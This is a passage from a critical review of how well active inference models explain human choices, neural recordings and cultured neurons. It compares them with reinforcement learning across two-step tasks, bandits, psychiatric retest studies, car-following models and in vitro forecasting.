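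Neither study tested information gain. Choosing a lottery with four snacks teaches the chooser nothing useful about the lottery, and the snack paper distinguishes keeping options open from reducing uncertainty. Not every active inference model predicts the bonus, either. It disappears if the modeller treats the prize as a noisy observation, as in the earlier example of the two machines with known odds, so the studies favour the version in which the prize is a state of the world.

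### The two-step task

Learning matters much more in the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first picks one of two symbols. One symbol leads to the first of two rooms 70 per cent of the time and to the second otherwise, and the other has the reverse odds. The participant then picks one of two options in that room, each of which pays out with its own slowly drifting probability.

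The task separates two ways of learning. Suppose someone picks a symbol, ends up in the room it rarely leads to, and wins there. A model-free learner, who repeats rewarded choices, will pick the same symbol again. A model-based learner, who uses the odds of reaching each room, will switch to the other symbol because it leads to that room more often. The standard reinforcement learning model is a hybrid that estimates how much each person relies on each method.

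Gijsen and colleagues compared this hybrid with active inference on four existing data sets. Their active inference models plan using the odds, keep a probability distribution over each option's chance of paying, and assign value to information about those chances. Since they did not know how people's beliefs fade, they fitted four versions with different rules for forgetting and compared them as a group with the hybrid. The table gives the estimated share of people whom the active inference group describes better.

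| Data set | People | Share using AIC | Share using BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock, to oneself | 36 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Shock, to someone else | the same 36 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Active inference clearly won in the two small data sets, with exceedance probabilities above 0.99, but AIC and BIC disagree about the larger ones, so the largest sample doesn't settle the comparison. Gijsen and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the extra parameters of the active inference models. But BIC penalises extra parameters more than AIC does, so it should have favoured active inference less, not more.

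Participants in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments, where the task was carefully explained through a story, planned more, and active inference seems to have gained its advantage from this planning. The more strongly a person's choices showed model-based planning, the better active inference did relative to the hybrid, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63 in the two data sets. Its relative performance correlated less strongly with λ, the weight of reward relative to information (−0.35 and −0.45). In simulations from the fitted models, active inference also reproduced the strong signs of planning in these data, which the hybrid underestimated. In the Online and Shock data, people were more inclined to repeat a rewarded first choice regardless of the route that had led to the reward. The hybrid did better on these data because this active inference model has no model-free part.

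Most estimates of λ fell into two clusters, one below 1 and the other close to the upper limit of 10, and about half of the people were sensitive to information gain. This sensitivity is the study's best evidence for information seeking, but it depends on how the model treats forgetting. In the model, an option becomes uncertain again when someone hasn't tried it for a while, so a person who alternates between rooms out of boredom could also have a low λ.

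The choices themselves showed exploration more directly. After a symbol had led to its usual room, Magic Carpet and Spaceship participants tended to pick the other symbol two and three trials later, whether or not they had won. Some also reported visiting one room several times on purpose before aiming for the other. The hybrid did not produce this pattern, and active inference produced only a weak version of it, even in simulations restricted to people with a low λ. Active inference, which values information, therefore did better than the hybrid, which doesn't, but it still missed much of the exploration it was supposed to explain.

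The models also differed in two ways unrelated to information. One was the learning rule for payoffs, and Gijsen and colleagues say this difference prevents a direct comparison of how the two models choose actions.

The models also plan differently. Suppose the options in one room pay 70 and 30 per cent of the time, while both options in the other pay 50 per cent. Someone who intends to take the better option should prefer the first room. The model-based part of the hybrid also favours that room, because it values each room by its best option. The active inference equation in the paper adds up the scores of both options in a room, so it rates the two rooms equally, apart from any value it places on information. If people plan to take the better option, this puts active inference at a disadvantage, which makes the way it learns a more likely source of its success.

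*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* reanalysed data from 23 of the Magic Carpet participants, adding their response times to their choices. It combined each model with a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for the two options accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary, so close decisions take longer. The active inference family beat the hybrid again, with an exceedance probability of 1 and an estimated share of about 0.9 under both criteria. Because the choices came from the same people, this result shows that the advantage holds under a different analysis, but it is not a replication in a new sample. The combined model captured response times in the second stage but not in the first, which the paper attributes to the design of the task.

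The refit also casts doubt on the individual estimates. In the full active inference model without response times, only one parameter had a correlation above 0.6 between true and recovered values, whereas Gijsen and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.85 for λ in the same data set. The difference probably arises because the two analyses simulated different parameter values. Gijsen and colleagues used the participants' fitted values, which for λ lie mostly in two distant clusters, so distinguishing 0.5 from 10 is enough to produce a high correlation. The refit drew values evenly across the whole range. The estimates therefore show with some confidence which extreme a participant is near, but are much less informative about participants in between.

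### When the learning rule does the work

A model that learns in a Bayesian way may fit people's choices better than basic reinforcement learning even if people place no value on information. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted people's choices between two slot machines with a greedy Bayesian learner, which places no value on information, and two versions of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that updates a running estimate for each option. Q-learning with a single constant learning rate switched machines more often than people did. The Bayesian learner, whose beliefs change less as evidence accumulates, and a Q-learner with biased learning rates both fit better, but the data could not distinguish between them.

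In *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (Adams, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2020), 75 people learned whether to press a button or hold still for each of four pictures. With a probability of 80 per cent, the right response won 10 pence for two of the pictures and avoided a loss of 10 pence for the other two. People find it easier to press for a reward and hold still to avoid a loss than to hold still for a reward and press to avoid a loss, which is called Pavlovian bias.

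When Adams and colleagues compared nine models across the whole sample, active inference came fifth, behind four reinforcement learning models with a Pavlovian bias. Its pseudo-R² was 0.224, compared with 0.270 for the best model. But among the 26 people who responded better than chance to every picture by the end, active inference came first, with 0.334 against 0.326 for the best reinforcement learning model. Adams and colleagues found the same pattern with other cut-offs for good performance.

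The active inference model has the four types of picture built in and only has to infer which type each picture is, while the reinforcement learning model has to learn the value of every response by trial and error. It makes sense that the first model describes people who worked out the rules and the second describes people who didn't. The active inference model also fitted consistent people better, even when they were consistently wrong. Information seeking does not explain its success, because the version that Adams and colleagues used scored actions only by how closely their likely outcomes matched the preferred ones.

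Part of the active inference model's advantage may come from forgetting. It lets beliefs about a picture fade while other pictures appear, and among the reinforcement learning models, the only one with forgetting fit the 26 good performers best. Adams and colleagues also multiplied the active inference model's preferences by the subject's beliefs about how common each type of picture was, because this improved the fit considerably during development, whereas the reinforcement learning models came mostly from earlier studies of the task.

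*Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of 443 people with depression, substance use disorders or neither. In each of 20 blocks, participants made 16 choices among three options with unknown chances of reward. A comparison of seven reinforcement learning models and eight active inference models favoured one of the active inference models, with a protected exceedance probability of 1. That model predicted 67 per cent of choices correctly and gave the chosen option an average probability of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

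This result has the largest sample of any that favours active inference, but the winning model has several features that don't come from expected free energy. It includes forgetting, choices that become noisier after bad surprises, and different learning rates for wins and losses. An ideal Bayesian would have no reason to treat wins and losses differently here. The comparison was between whole models, so it doesn't show how much of the better fit is due to information gain. The winning model also has a parameter for pessimism about untried options, which reduces exploration by making them less appealing.

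It is also not unusual for a model to beat ordinary reinforcement learning. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* compares reinforcement learning with a model based on animal foraging, in which people ask whether the current option is still good enough instead of comparing it with the alternative. In one experiment, the two options' chances of paying always added up to one. Over 28,200 choices by 94 people, the foraging model fit better, with an AIC of about 14,117 against 14,746 for the traditional model. The difference is clear but small per choice, with the geometric mean of the probability given to the chosen option at about 0.79 for the foraging model and 0.78 for the traditional one.

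Information gain could not explain this advantage. If the two options' chances of winning add up to one and people know it, a win on one is exactly as informative as a loss on the other, so both choices are always equally informative. An active inference subject with these beliefs chooses by a softmax on expected reward. The foraging model must be capturing something else about how people choose, perhaps that they tend to stay with an option until it disappoints them.

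Active inference models are not flexible enough to fit every pattern of choices. When *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* simulated choices with Q-learning, all three of its active inference models fitted them poorly. A good fit is therefore some evidence about how a person chooses, but which part of the model it supports depends on the rival model in the comparison.

### Do free weights still test the theory?

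*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* compared active inference with reinforcement learning while recording brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). Twenty-five people collected apples over 120 trials. A safe path always gave 6 apples, and a risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. Before choosing a path, participants could often give up one apple to learn the context from a ranger, and they usually did.

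A reward maximiser would also buy the information. Without it, both paths give 6 apples on average. With it, the participant can take the risky path in the good context and the safe one in the bad context, for an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving the ranger one. So the ranger's popularity doesn't show that people value information for its own sake. Participants' choices of path when they didn't know the context are a better test. Both paths then gave the same number of apples on average, and participants could learn about payoffs only by taking the risky one, but they chose the two about equally often. Either they placed little value on this kind of learning, or a dislike of variable payoffs offset the value they placed on it.

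Active inference had a better BIC than the two reinforcement learning models, but the paper describes those models as basic. They had two and three free parameters, while active inference had five. Three of the five are the free weights mentioned earlier, on learning the payoffs, learning the context and reaching preferred outcomes. The theory adds these three terms without weights, so fitting a model that weights them separately may not test the theory.

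The answer depends on how many kinds of information the task offers. Write V for the expected preference on a scale where λ multiplies it, and I for the information gain. The theory gives

score = γ (λV + I_payoffs + I_context)

and the model with free weights gives

score = w₁V + w₂I_payoffs + w₃I_context

The second equation reduces to the first when w₁ = γλ and w₂ = w₃ = γ. For an experimenter who would estimate λ and γ anyway, freeing the weights therefore removes only one restriction, that w₂ equals w₃. Someone with w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 2 violates it, giving a nat about the context four times as much weight as a nat about the payoffs, and no values of λ and γ can reproduce that.

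The experimenter could fit both versions and check whether the free weights improve the score enough to justify one extra parameter, or whether the two information weights are about equal across people. The paper showed that the weighted model beat reinforcement learning, but it did not test the theory's own restriction this way. Even if the restriction failed, the cause might be a wrong assumption about people's initial beliefs about payoffs. The paper also estimated the strength of these beliefs, which determine how much people learn from each outcome, and a wrong assumption about them would distort w₂ but not w₃.

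In a task with only one kind of information, such as a bandit whose state is visible, treating the weights as fixed doesn't make active inference stricter. There are two weights and two parameters, and any positive pair of weights corresponds to some λ and γ. The theory still predicts the shape of the information bonus and that information should attract people rather than repel them. Beyond that, it can fail only if λ and γ have to stay the same when the experimenter changes how much there is to learn.

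The paper defends its weights with the complete class theorem, suggesting that they are in effect prior beliefs about the precision of preferences and contingencies. But the theorem does not cover information gain. Also, if every weight counts as a prior, a person who avoids information has an unusual prior, and the theory loses one of its few clear predictions. Free weights are useful for describing how people differ. A model that uses them supports the claim that people respond to information, but it supports expected free energy only to the extent that the weights match what the theory requires.

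### What the brain measures add

Three of the studies also looked for brain activity that tracked quantities in the models. In the limited-offer study, the quantity was the precision γ, which the modelled subject infers from round to round. It rises when the high offer arrives and falls when the offer disappears. Friston and co-workers had proposed that dopamine signals this precision. Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that activity in the parts of the midbrain containing most of the brain's dopamine neurons followed the model's estimates of γ.

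Because γ rises when the prospects are good, the signal could reflect expected reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues therefore added expected value and the current offer to the analysis. Of the two midbrain regions, precision still had a significant effect in the ventral tegmental area and narrowly missed significance in the substantia nigra, while neither expected value nor the offer had a significant effect. This favours precision, but the measures overlap heavily because the model's equation makes precision a function of expected value. Functional imaging also detects blood flow, not dopamine, and the effect of *changes* in precision was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

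Adams and colleagues measured dopamine receptors more directly in 25 of their participants, using positron emission tomography (PET) to estimate how many receptors of a particular type were free to bind a tracer. People with more free receptors in the limbic striatum, a region involved in motivation, chose more randomly. Receptor availability was related about equally strongly to the active inference parameter that sets prior precision (P = 0.029) and to one of the reinforcement learning noise parameters (r = −0.46, P = 0.020). A combined measure from both models had a stronger relationship than either alone.

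If both models' noise parameters correlate with the same receptors, the scan can't show which model is right. But it suggests that the randomness in people's choices is a stable biological trait as well as residual error in the model fit. The direction of the correlation fits the idea that dopamine makes choices more consistent, because dopamine occupies receptors and leaves fewer of them free. However, a person can also have more free receptors because they have more receptors in total, and a single scan can't distinguish between these explanations.

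The EEG study correlated brain activity with expected free energy and its separate terms. Expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole during the decision about the ranger and in the middle frontal gyrus during the choice of path. The value of learning the context and the value of learning the payoffs correlated with activity in partly different regions. However, expected free energy includes expected reward, which also correlated strongly with activity in the middle frontal gyrus during the choice of path. The paper reports that only some of the regions survived correction for multiple tests, and that it located the activity with an average head model instead of a scan of each participant. All the regressors came from the active inference model, so the results show where its quantities might be found in the brain, but not whether a quantity from reinforcement learning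 would have correlated with the activity as well.

### Information seeking and the rest of the framework

The winning active inference models did not all win for the same reason. The table lists how each active inference model differed from its rivals, leaving out the refit of the two-step data.

| Task and study | What the active inference model had that the rivals lacked | Valued information? | Result |
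|---|---|---|---|
| Limited offers, Schwartenbeck and colleagues | A bonus for varied outcomes | No | Ahead of expected utility |
| Snack lotteries, Schwartenbeck and colleagues | A bonus for varied outcomes | No | Ahead if precision varies between people |
| Two-step task, Gijsen and colleagues | Distributions as beliefs, forgetting, information gain | Yes | Ahead in two of four data sets |
| Pressing or holding still, Adams and colleagues | Knowledge of the task's structure, changing precision | No | Behind overall, ahead for good performers |
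| Apples, *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* | Separate weights for two kinds of information | Yes | Ahead of basic rivals |

The table omits the three-armed bandit study by Hakimi and colleagues because its fifteen models varied in too many ways to be summarised by a single difference.

These results count against the simplest account of choice, in which people maximise expected reward with some noise. They are weaker evidence for active inference as a single theory, because a liking for varied outcomes, Bayesian learning and a value on information are separable ideas, and an economist or a reinforcement learning researcher could adopt any one without the others. The studies that tested a liking for variety did not test information seeking, and those that included information seeking also changed the learning rule or the number of parameters. No study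 here shows that all three ideas are needed to explain the same people's choices.

Critics have made a similar complaint about active inference as a whole. *Prediction in action*, a review that tries to answer them, reports that they struggle to derive distinct, falsifiable predictions from the framework and see little clear empirical grounding for it. In *Predict this*, Samara (2026) asks what explanations from the wider family of predictive processing theories must specify before anyone can test them.

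The evidence for information seeking is better but still modest. About half of the two-step participants appeared to value information, and the bandit study by Horvath and colleagues, which hid some outcomes, found the same sensitivity under cleaner conditions. It is unclear from these results whether people value information in the amounts that expected free energy prescribes. Reinforcement learning models can also include bonuses for uncertain options. Gijsen and colleagues mention a fixed bonus for the least explored option and a bonus that depends on how many times a person has tried an option, but they did not include either in their comparison.

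The two bonuses predict that curiosity fades at different rates. Reinforcement learning models often use a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the belief about an option's chance of paying. For a machine that pays half the time, starting from no knowledge, the bonuses fall as follows, each scaled to 1 for the untried machine.

| Plays so far | Information gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
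| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Someone who follows expected free energy should lose three quarters of their curiosity about a machine after playing it eight times, while someone who follows the rival bonus should lose about half. An experimenter could test this by having people play one machine zero, four or eight times, telling them the odds of the other, and finding the announced odds at which they become indifferent between the two. With λ = 1, someone who follows expected free energy would accept a chance of winning about 10 percentage points lower to try an unplayed machine, and about 2 points lower after eight plays. If someone who follows the rival bonus also accepted 10 points at the start, they would still accept about 5 after eight plays.

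## Predictions for data the model was not fitted to

Most of the comparisons so far scored each model on the same choices used to fit its parameters. A stronger test is to keep the fitted parameters fixed and predict new data, preferably alongside a rival model that does the same. Researchers have tried to make such predictions for patients who came back after a year, for drivers, and for neurons growing in a dish.

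### The same patients a year later

Ryan Smith and co-workers in Tulsa, Oklahoma, have followed people with depression, anxiety or substance use disorders, along with healthy comparison participants. In one task, participants place a figure on a runway with nine positions. On most trials, one end stands for a pleasant picture and sound, and the other for an unpleasant picture and sound plus two, four or six points. Each step towards an end makes its outcome 10 percentage points more likely, up to 90 per cent. The points are not worth any money.

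The modellers fix A, B and D and estimate two parameters. "Emotion conflict" is the number of points that would make up for the unpleasant outcome. "Decision uncertainty" is the β of the hyperprior on γ, so higher values mean more random choices.

Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, fitted the model to 325 people who did the task twice, a year apart, and to 30 healthy people who did it twice within three weeks. Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, preregistered a replication with 480 new people, 287 of whom returned for a second visit. The table gives intraclass correlations, which are 1 if people keep the same positions relative to one another and 0 if the two visits are unrelated.

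| Sample | Interval | Emotion conflict | Decision uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, 325 people | 1 year | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Second sample, 287 people | 1 year | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Healthy people, 30 | 2–3 weeks | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The group differences in emotion conflict were also stable. In the second sample, healthy people initially weighed the unpleasant outcome like a loss of about 3.5 points, compared with 3.0 for people with depression or anxiety and 1.7 for people with substance use disorders. A year later the figures were 3.8, 2.9 and 1.8. The lower values in people with depression or anxiety surprised the researchers, since these people often avoid too much in daily life. The difference came mainly from women. In the first sample, decision uncertainty was higher in people with substance use disorders than in healthy people at both visits, but this difference did not replicate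 in the second sample.

Neither parameter predicted who would get better. In the first sample, the starting values did not predict changes in depression, anxiety or drug use over the year. The only significant result was that people with higher emotion conflict later had a larger increase in behavioural inhibition, a questionnaire measure of sensitivity to threat (p = 0.04). Testing two parameters against ten scales gives about twenty tests, so one result at this level would be expected by chance. The association did not replicate in the second sample.

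Mehta and colleagues did better at predicting diagnoses. They pooled the two samples, trained a classifier on four fifths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every patient had been in the test set. The classifier used both parameters from both visits, plus age and sex, to separate people with only depression or anxiety from people with only substance use disorders. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, was 0.71, compared with 0.47 using age and sex alone. Leaving out either parameter made the classifier much worse.

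The classifier diagnosed people it was not fitted to, but it did not forecast anything later, and age and sex are weak baselines. In the second sample, people with substance use disorders scored about 57 on a reading test and people with depression or anxiety about 63. If those scores are roughly bell-shaped, the reading test alone would correctly order a random pair, one person from each group, about 76 per cent of the time. The classifier's figure for detecting substance use disorders among all patients was also 76 per cent. The group differences in emotion conflict remained after adjusting for reading, so the parameter isn't just a proxy for reading score, but the classifier was never compared with the reading test.

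### What a stable parameter shows

A stable parameter shows that people differ in some lasting way that the task detects, but not that the model describes the difference correctly. In the T-maze, a subject who distrusts the cue can behave like one who doesn't care much about the reward. If the distrust lasts for years, the mistaken estimate of weak preferences will be stable too.

Comparing the model's parameters with simpler measures helps to show what the model contributes. In the second runway sample, the average position people chose had retest correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the type of trial, compared with 0.70 for the model's emotion conflict parameter. The variability of their positions had retest correlations between 0.37 and 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the decision uncertainty parameter. So most of the stability was already in the raw choices. *Test-Retest Reliability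 of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, which covers two other tasks, reports that model parameters were generally less reliable than simple summaries.

The runway model also cannot predict that someone will favour the middle of the runway. The expected log preference changes by the same amount with every step, so the most probable position is always one of the two ends. Raising decision uncertainty flattens the probabilities but never makes the middle the most probable position. If someone hedges by standing in the middle on every trial, the closest the model can get is to give all nine positions equal probability, and the fitted decision uncertainty will be very high even though the person is perfectly consistent. If that person hedges again a year later, the estimate will be very stable, so a retest would not reveal the problem.

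For the same reason, the model's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. At the second visit, the position with the highest predicted probability matched the person's choice on 81 per cent of trials in both samples, and both papers compare this with a chance level of 11 per cent, or one in nine. But nearly all the matches must have been at the two ends, and picking one of the ends at random on each trial would have been right at least 40 per cent of the time.

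The task also can't favour active inference over expected utility. Participants know their position, the type of trial and the odds, so no position offers information gain. Apart from how it infers γ, the model then reduces to a softmax on expected utility, and an economist could have estimated the same two quantities.

The studies also re-estimated the parameters at the second visit and correlated the two sets of estimates, rather than using each person's first estimates to predict their sixty later choices. Decision uncertainty fell in all groups over the year, perhaps because people remembered the task. The model does not explain this fall, so predictions from the first estimates would probably have been systematically wrong.

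*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* tested whether a reinforcement learning model fitted to one session could predict choices in a later one, with its parameters held fixed. Forty-seven people played a four-armed bandit twice, two weeks apart. Each person's estimates from the first session predicted 42 per cent of their choices in the second, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. This was better than using the average of the other participants' estimates, but not significantly better than using the mean of the group prior from the first session. Much of the predictive success therefore came from knowing how people in general play, and little from knowing the individual. Researchers could run the same test on an active inference model using existing data.

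### Learning from losses

Active inference has more to explain in a bandit task, because people have to learn the odds. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, retested 83 people with substance use disorders and 48 healthy people after a year. They used the same three-armed bandit task as Hakimi and colleagues. Of the ten active inference models they compared, the same one performed best at both visits. It has five parameters, including separate learning rates for wins and losses.

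Retest correlations depend on how much people change and on how well the data determine each parameter. If estimates correlate with the true values at r, then estimates from two sessions correlate at only r² even if nobody changes. The researchers also reported parameter recovery, which gives r for simulated choices, so the last column of the table shows the retest correlation divided by r². This assumes that real choices are as informative as the simulated ones.

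| Parameter | Recovery (r) | Retest after a year | Retest, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Learning rate for wins | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Action precision | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Insensitivity to information | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Insensitivity to information is the strength of a person's starting beliefs. A high value makes new options less interesting, so this parameter directly affects information gain. It was also the least stable of the five. Parameters from other tasks can be similarly unstable. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, the average retest correlation was 0.43 when each session was fitted separately and 0.64 when both sessions were fitted with a single model that accounts for the noise in each estimate.

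The clearest group difference was that people with substance use disorders learned more slowly from losses, at both visits. This might help explain why someone keeps using a drug despite the harm it does, but the interpretation depends on the model. Hakimi and colleagues later refitted the first-visit choices with models that could also include forgetting. They found only moderate evidence for slower learning from losses (posterior probability 0.85) but very strong evidence for faster forgetting (posterior probability near 1). The earlier model had no forgetting parameter, so its learning rates may have partly reflected the difference in forgetting.

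As with the runway, the parameters did not predict the severity of drug problems a year later in the patients as a whole. But among the 61 stimulant users, those who learned faster from losses at the start had worse drug problems at follow-up (r = 0.40 after adjusting for age, sex and reading). This runs against the group difference, since people with substance use disorders learned more slowly from losses than healthy people. Smith and colleagues speculate that slow learning from bad experiences might help someone tolerate the unpleasant parts of recovery. None of the correlations with later severity remained significant after correction for all thirty tests, so they would have to be confirmed in a second sample before anyone could use them in a clinic.

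### Following a car

Driving provides long records of behaviour outside the laboratory, and serious rival models of it already exist. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, trained a model on recordings of drivers following another vehicle. The model learns both its beliefs about how the traffic ahead will develop and its preferences for particular situations from these recordings, whereas the modeller of a T-maze sets most of them by hand.

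The researchers compared this agent with the Intelligent Driver Model and two neural networks trained by behaviour cloning. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule in traffic research, calculates acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy what the recorded driver did in each situation.

In the tests, the active inference agent predicted the drivers' controls significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model, and about as accurately as the neural networks in three of the four evaluations. Of the human studies here, this one comes closest to a proper forecast, because the researchers trained the competing models first and then had them predict the same behaviour.

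The agent outperformed the Intelligent Driver Model, but this is weak evidence for expected free energy because the agent is much more flexible than a fixed rule. The networks, which are also flexible, did about as well as the agent without any beliefs or preferences. A more informative comparison would be with a model that has the same learned beliefs and preferences but assigns no value to information.

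Wei and colleagues claim that their agent has another advantage over the networks, because a person can inspect what it has learned. The learned distributions agreed with theories of driver behaviour, and plotting them helped the researchers find and correct errors caused by gaps in the training data. This is useful to people testing automated vehicles, who need to know why a simulated driver braked. But inspection doesn't solve the identifiability problem. A driver who keeps a long gap may dislike short gaps, or may expect the car ahead to brake suddenly, and ordinary car following may not show which. Recordings that included warnings of braking ahead could help, as announcing the reward's location does in the T-maze.

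Other driving models are meant to cover a wider range of situations. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström and colleagues, 2023) models how drivers deal with blocked views and with tasks that take their eyes off the road. Active inference suits these situations because looking at the road is an action that provides information. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) extends this model to emergencies and tests it in three very different scenarios. The extended model is meant to reproduce which manoeuvre drivers choose, how quickly they react and how often they crash.

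One model that covers three scenarios is more informative than three separate models, provided that its parameters stay the same throughout. The extended model also includes mechanisms that researchers had already established in drivers, such as looming (the growth of an approaching object in the visual field) and the gradual accumulation of evidence before a response. Some of the agreement with human reactions therefore comes from these mechanisms, which a rival model could include without using expected free energy.

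### Forecasting how cultured neurons learn

The clearest prediction in this literature is about neural responses, not choices. Takuya Isomura and co-workers grow neurons from rat cortex on a plate of electrodes that both stimulate the cells and record from them. Two hidden sources determine which electrodes deliver a pulse. For example, half of the electrodes might mostly follow the first source and the other half the second. The neurons receive only the mixture. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* reports that, with repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

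Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, worked out how an ideal Bayesian observer would respond to the stimuli given to cultured neurons, then tested whether a mapping from those responses could account for the recorded ones. They fitted the mapping to data they already had. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, identified the generative model from early data and used it to predict the rest of the experiment.

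Their method relies on a correspondence between a simple neural network and Bayesian inference.

| In the network | In the inference |
|---|---|
| Activity of a group of neurons | Belief that a source is active |
| Strength of the connections from the electrodes | Likelihood mapping A |
| Adjustable part of the firing threshold | Prior over the sources, D |
| Change in the connections | Learning of A |

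The forecast has four steps:

1. Assume that the culture behaves like a network of this type, in which activity and connections both change so as to lower the same quantity, the variational free energy.
2. Estimate the thresholds and the connection strengths from the early responses, and translate them into a prior and a likelihood mapping.
3. Run the learning equations forwards with the stimuli that the culture is going to receive, without using its later activity.
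4. Compare the predicted responses and connections with those that the culture develops.

The form of the equations, the priors and the starting connections are fixed before the test. The forecast could have failed, because the assumption in the first step ties the learning rule to the way the neurons respond. A culture could respond to the early stimuli as the model requires and then learn by a different rule, or not learn at all.

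*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) describes the outcome as a quantitative prediction of changes in both activity and connections. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. Isomura and colleagues also found that using drugs to make the cells either more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the sources, as altered priors would. However, a large change in excitability might disrupt almost any network, so the drug results are less specific evidence than the forecast.

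A forecast can also closely match the final connections without predicting how they change, because connections that start out strong tend to stay strong. If the starting strengths have a standard deviation of 1, and learning adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a forecast of no change correlates at 0.89 with the final strengths. A better score would measure how well the model predicts the changes. The model should also be compared with simpler methods on the same forecast, such as drawing a smooth curve through the early sessions and extending it.

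A more basic objection is that a broad class of networks can be rewritten in Bayesian form. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* presents this as a general result. A single neuron shows why it holds. Suppose a source is active half the time, and an electrode delivers a pulse 75 per cent of the time when the source is active and 25 per cent when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that the source is active are 1.1 after a pulse and −1.1 after no pulse. A simple model neuron that adds up weighted inputs and subtracts a threshold gives the same values with a weight of 2.2 and a threshold of 1.1. Any other weight and threshold would also match some prior and likelihood.

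Many combinations of prior and likelihood can match the same data, because a change in one can offset a change in the other, as it can in a person's choices. The modeller therefore has to add assumptions, for example about how the connections encode the likelihood.

Even though some Bayesian description exists, one estimated from early responses could still fail to predict later learning, so the forecast is not trivial. But the forecast supports the network equations, which can be used without calling the thresholds priors. A neuroscientist who describes the culture as cells with thresholds and a suitable learning rule would make exactly the same prediction, so no result from the culture could distinguish this account from the Bayesian one.

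The experiment also leaves out the parts of active inference that matter most for choice. The cultures had no options and their activity did not affect the stimuli, so the model needed no prior preferences or expected free energy. If the forecast is right, it supports only the account of perception and learning in these cells.

Another experiment, published in 2022, did give cultures something to control. Their activity moved a paddle in the video game Pong, and they received unpredictable noise when they missed the ball. The cultures got better at the game. Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't explain this because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle implies that cultures will avoid unpredictable input. The principle helped the experimenters choose the feedback, but a reinforcement learning modeller could now count the noise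 as a punishment and fit the same improvement.

Friston and colleagues reproduced the play in a simulation after the experiment. To make a forecast, researchers would have to estimate a culture's beliefs and preferences from its first minutes of play, keep those estimates fixed, and predict how it plays when the game changes. They should also use the same minutes to make a prediction with a reinforcement learner that treats noise as a punishment.
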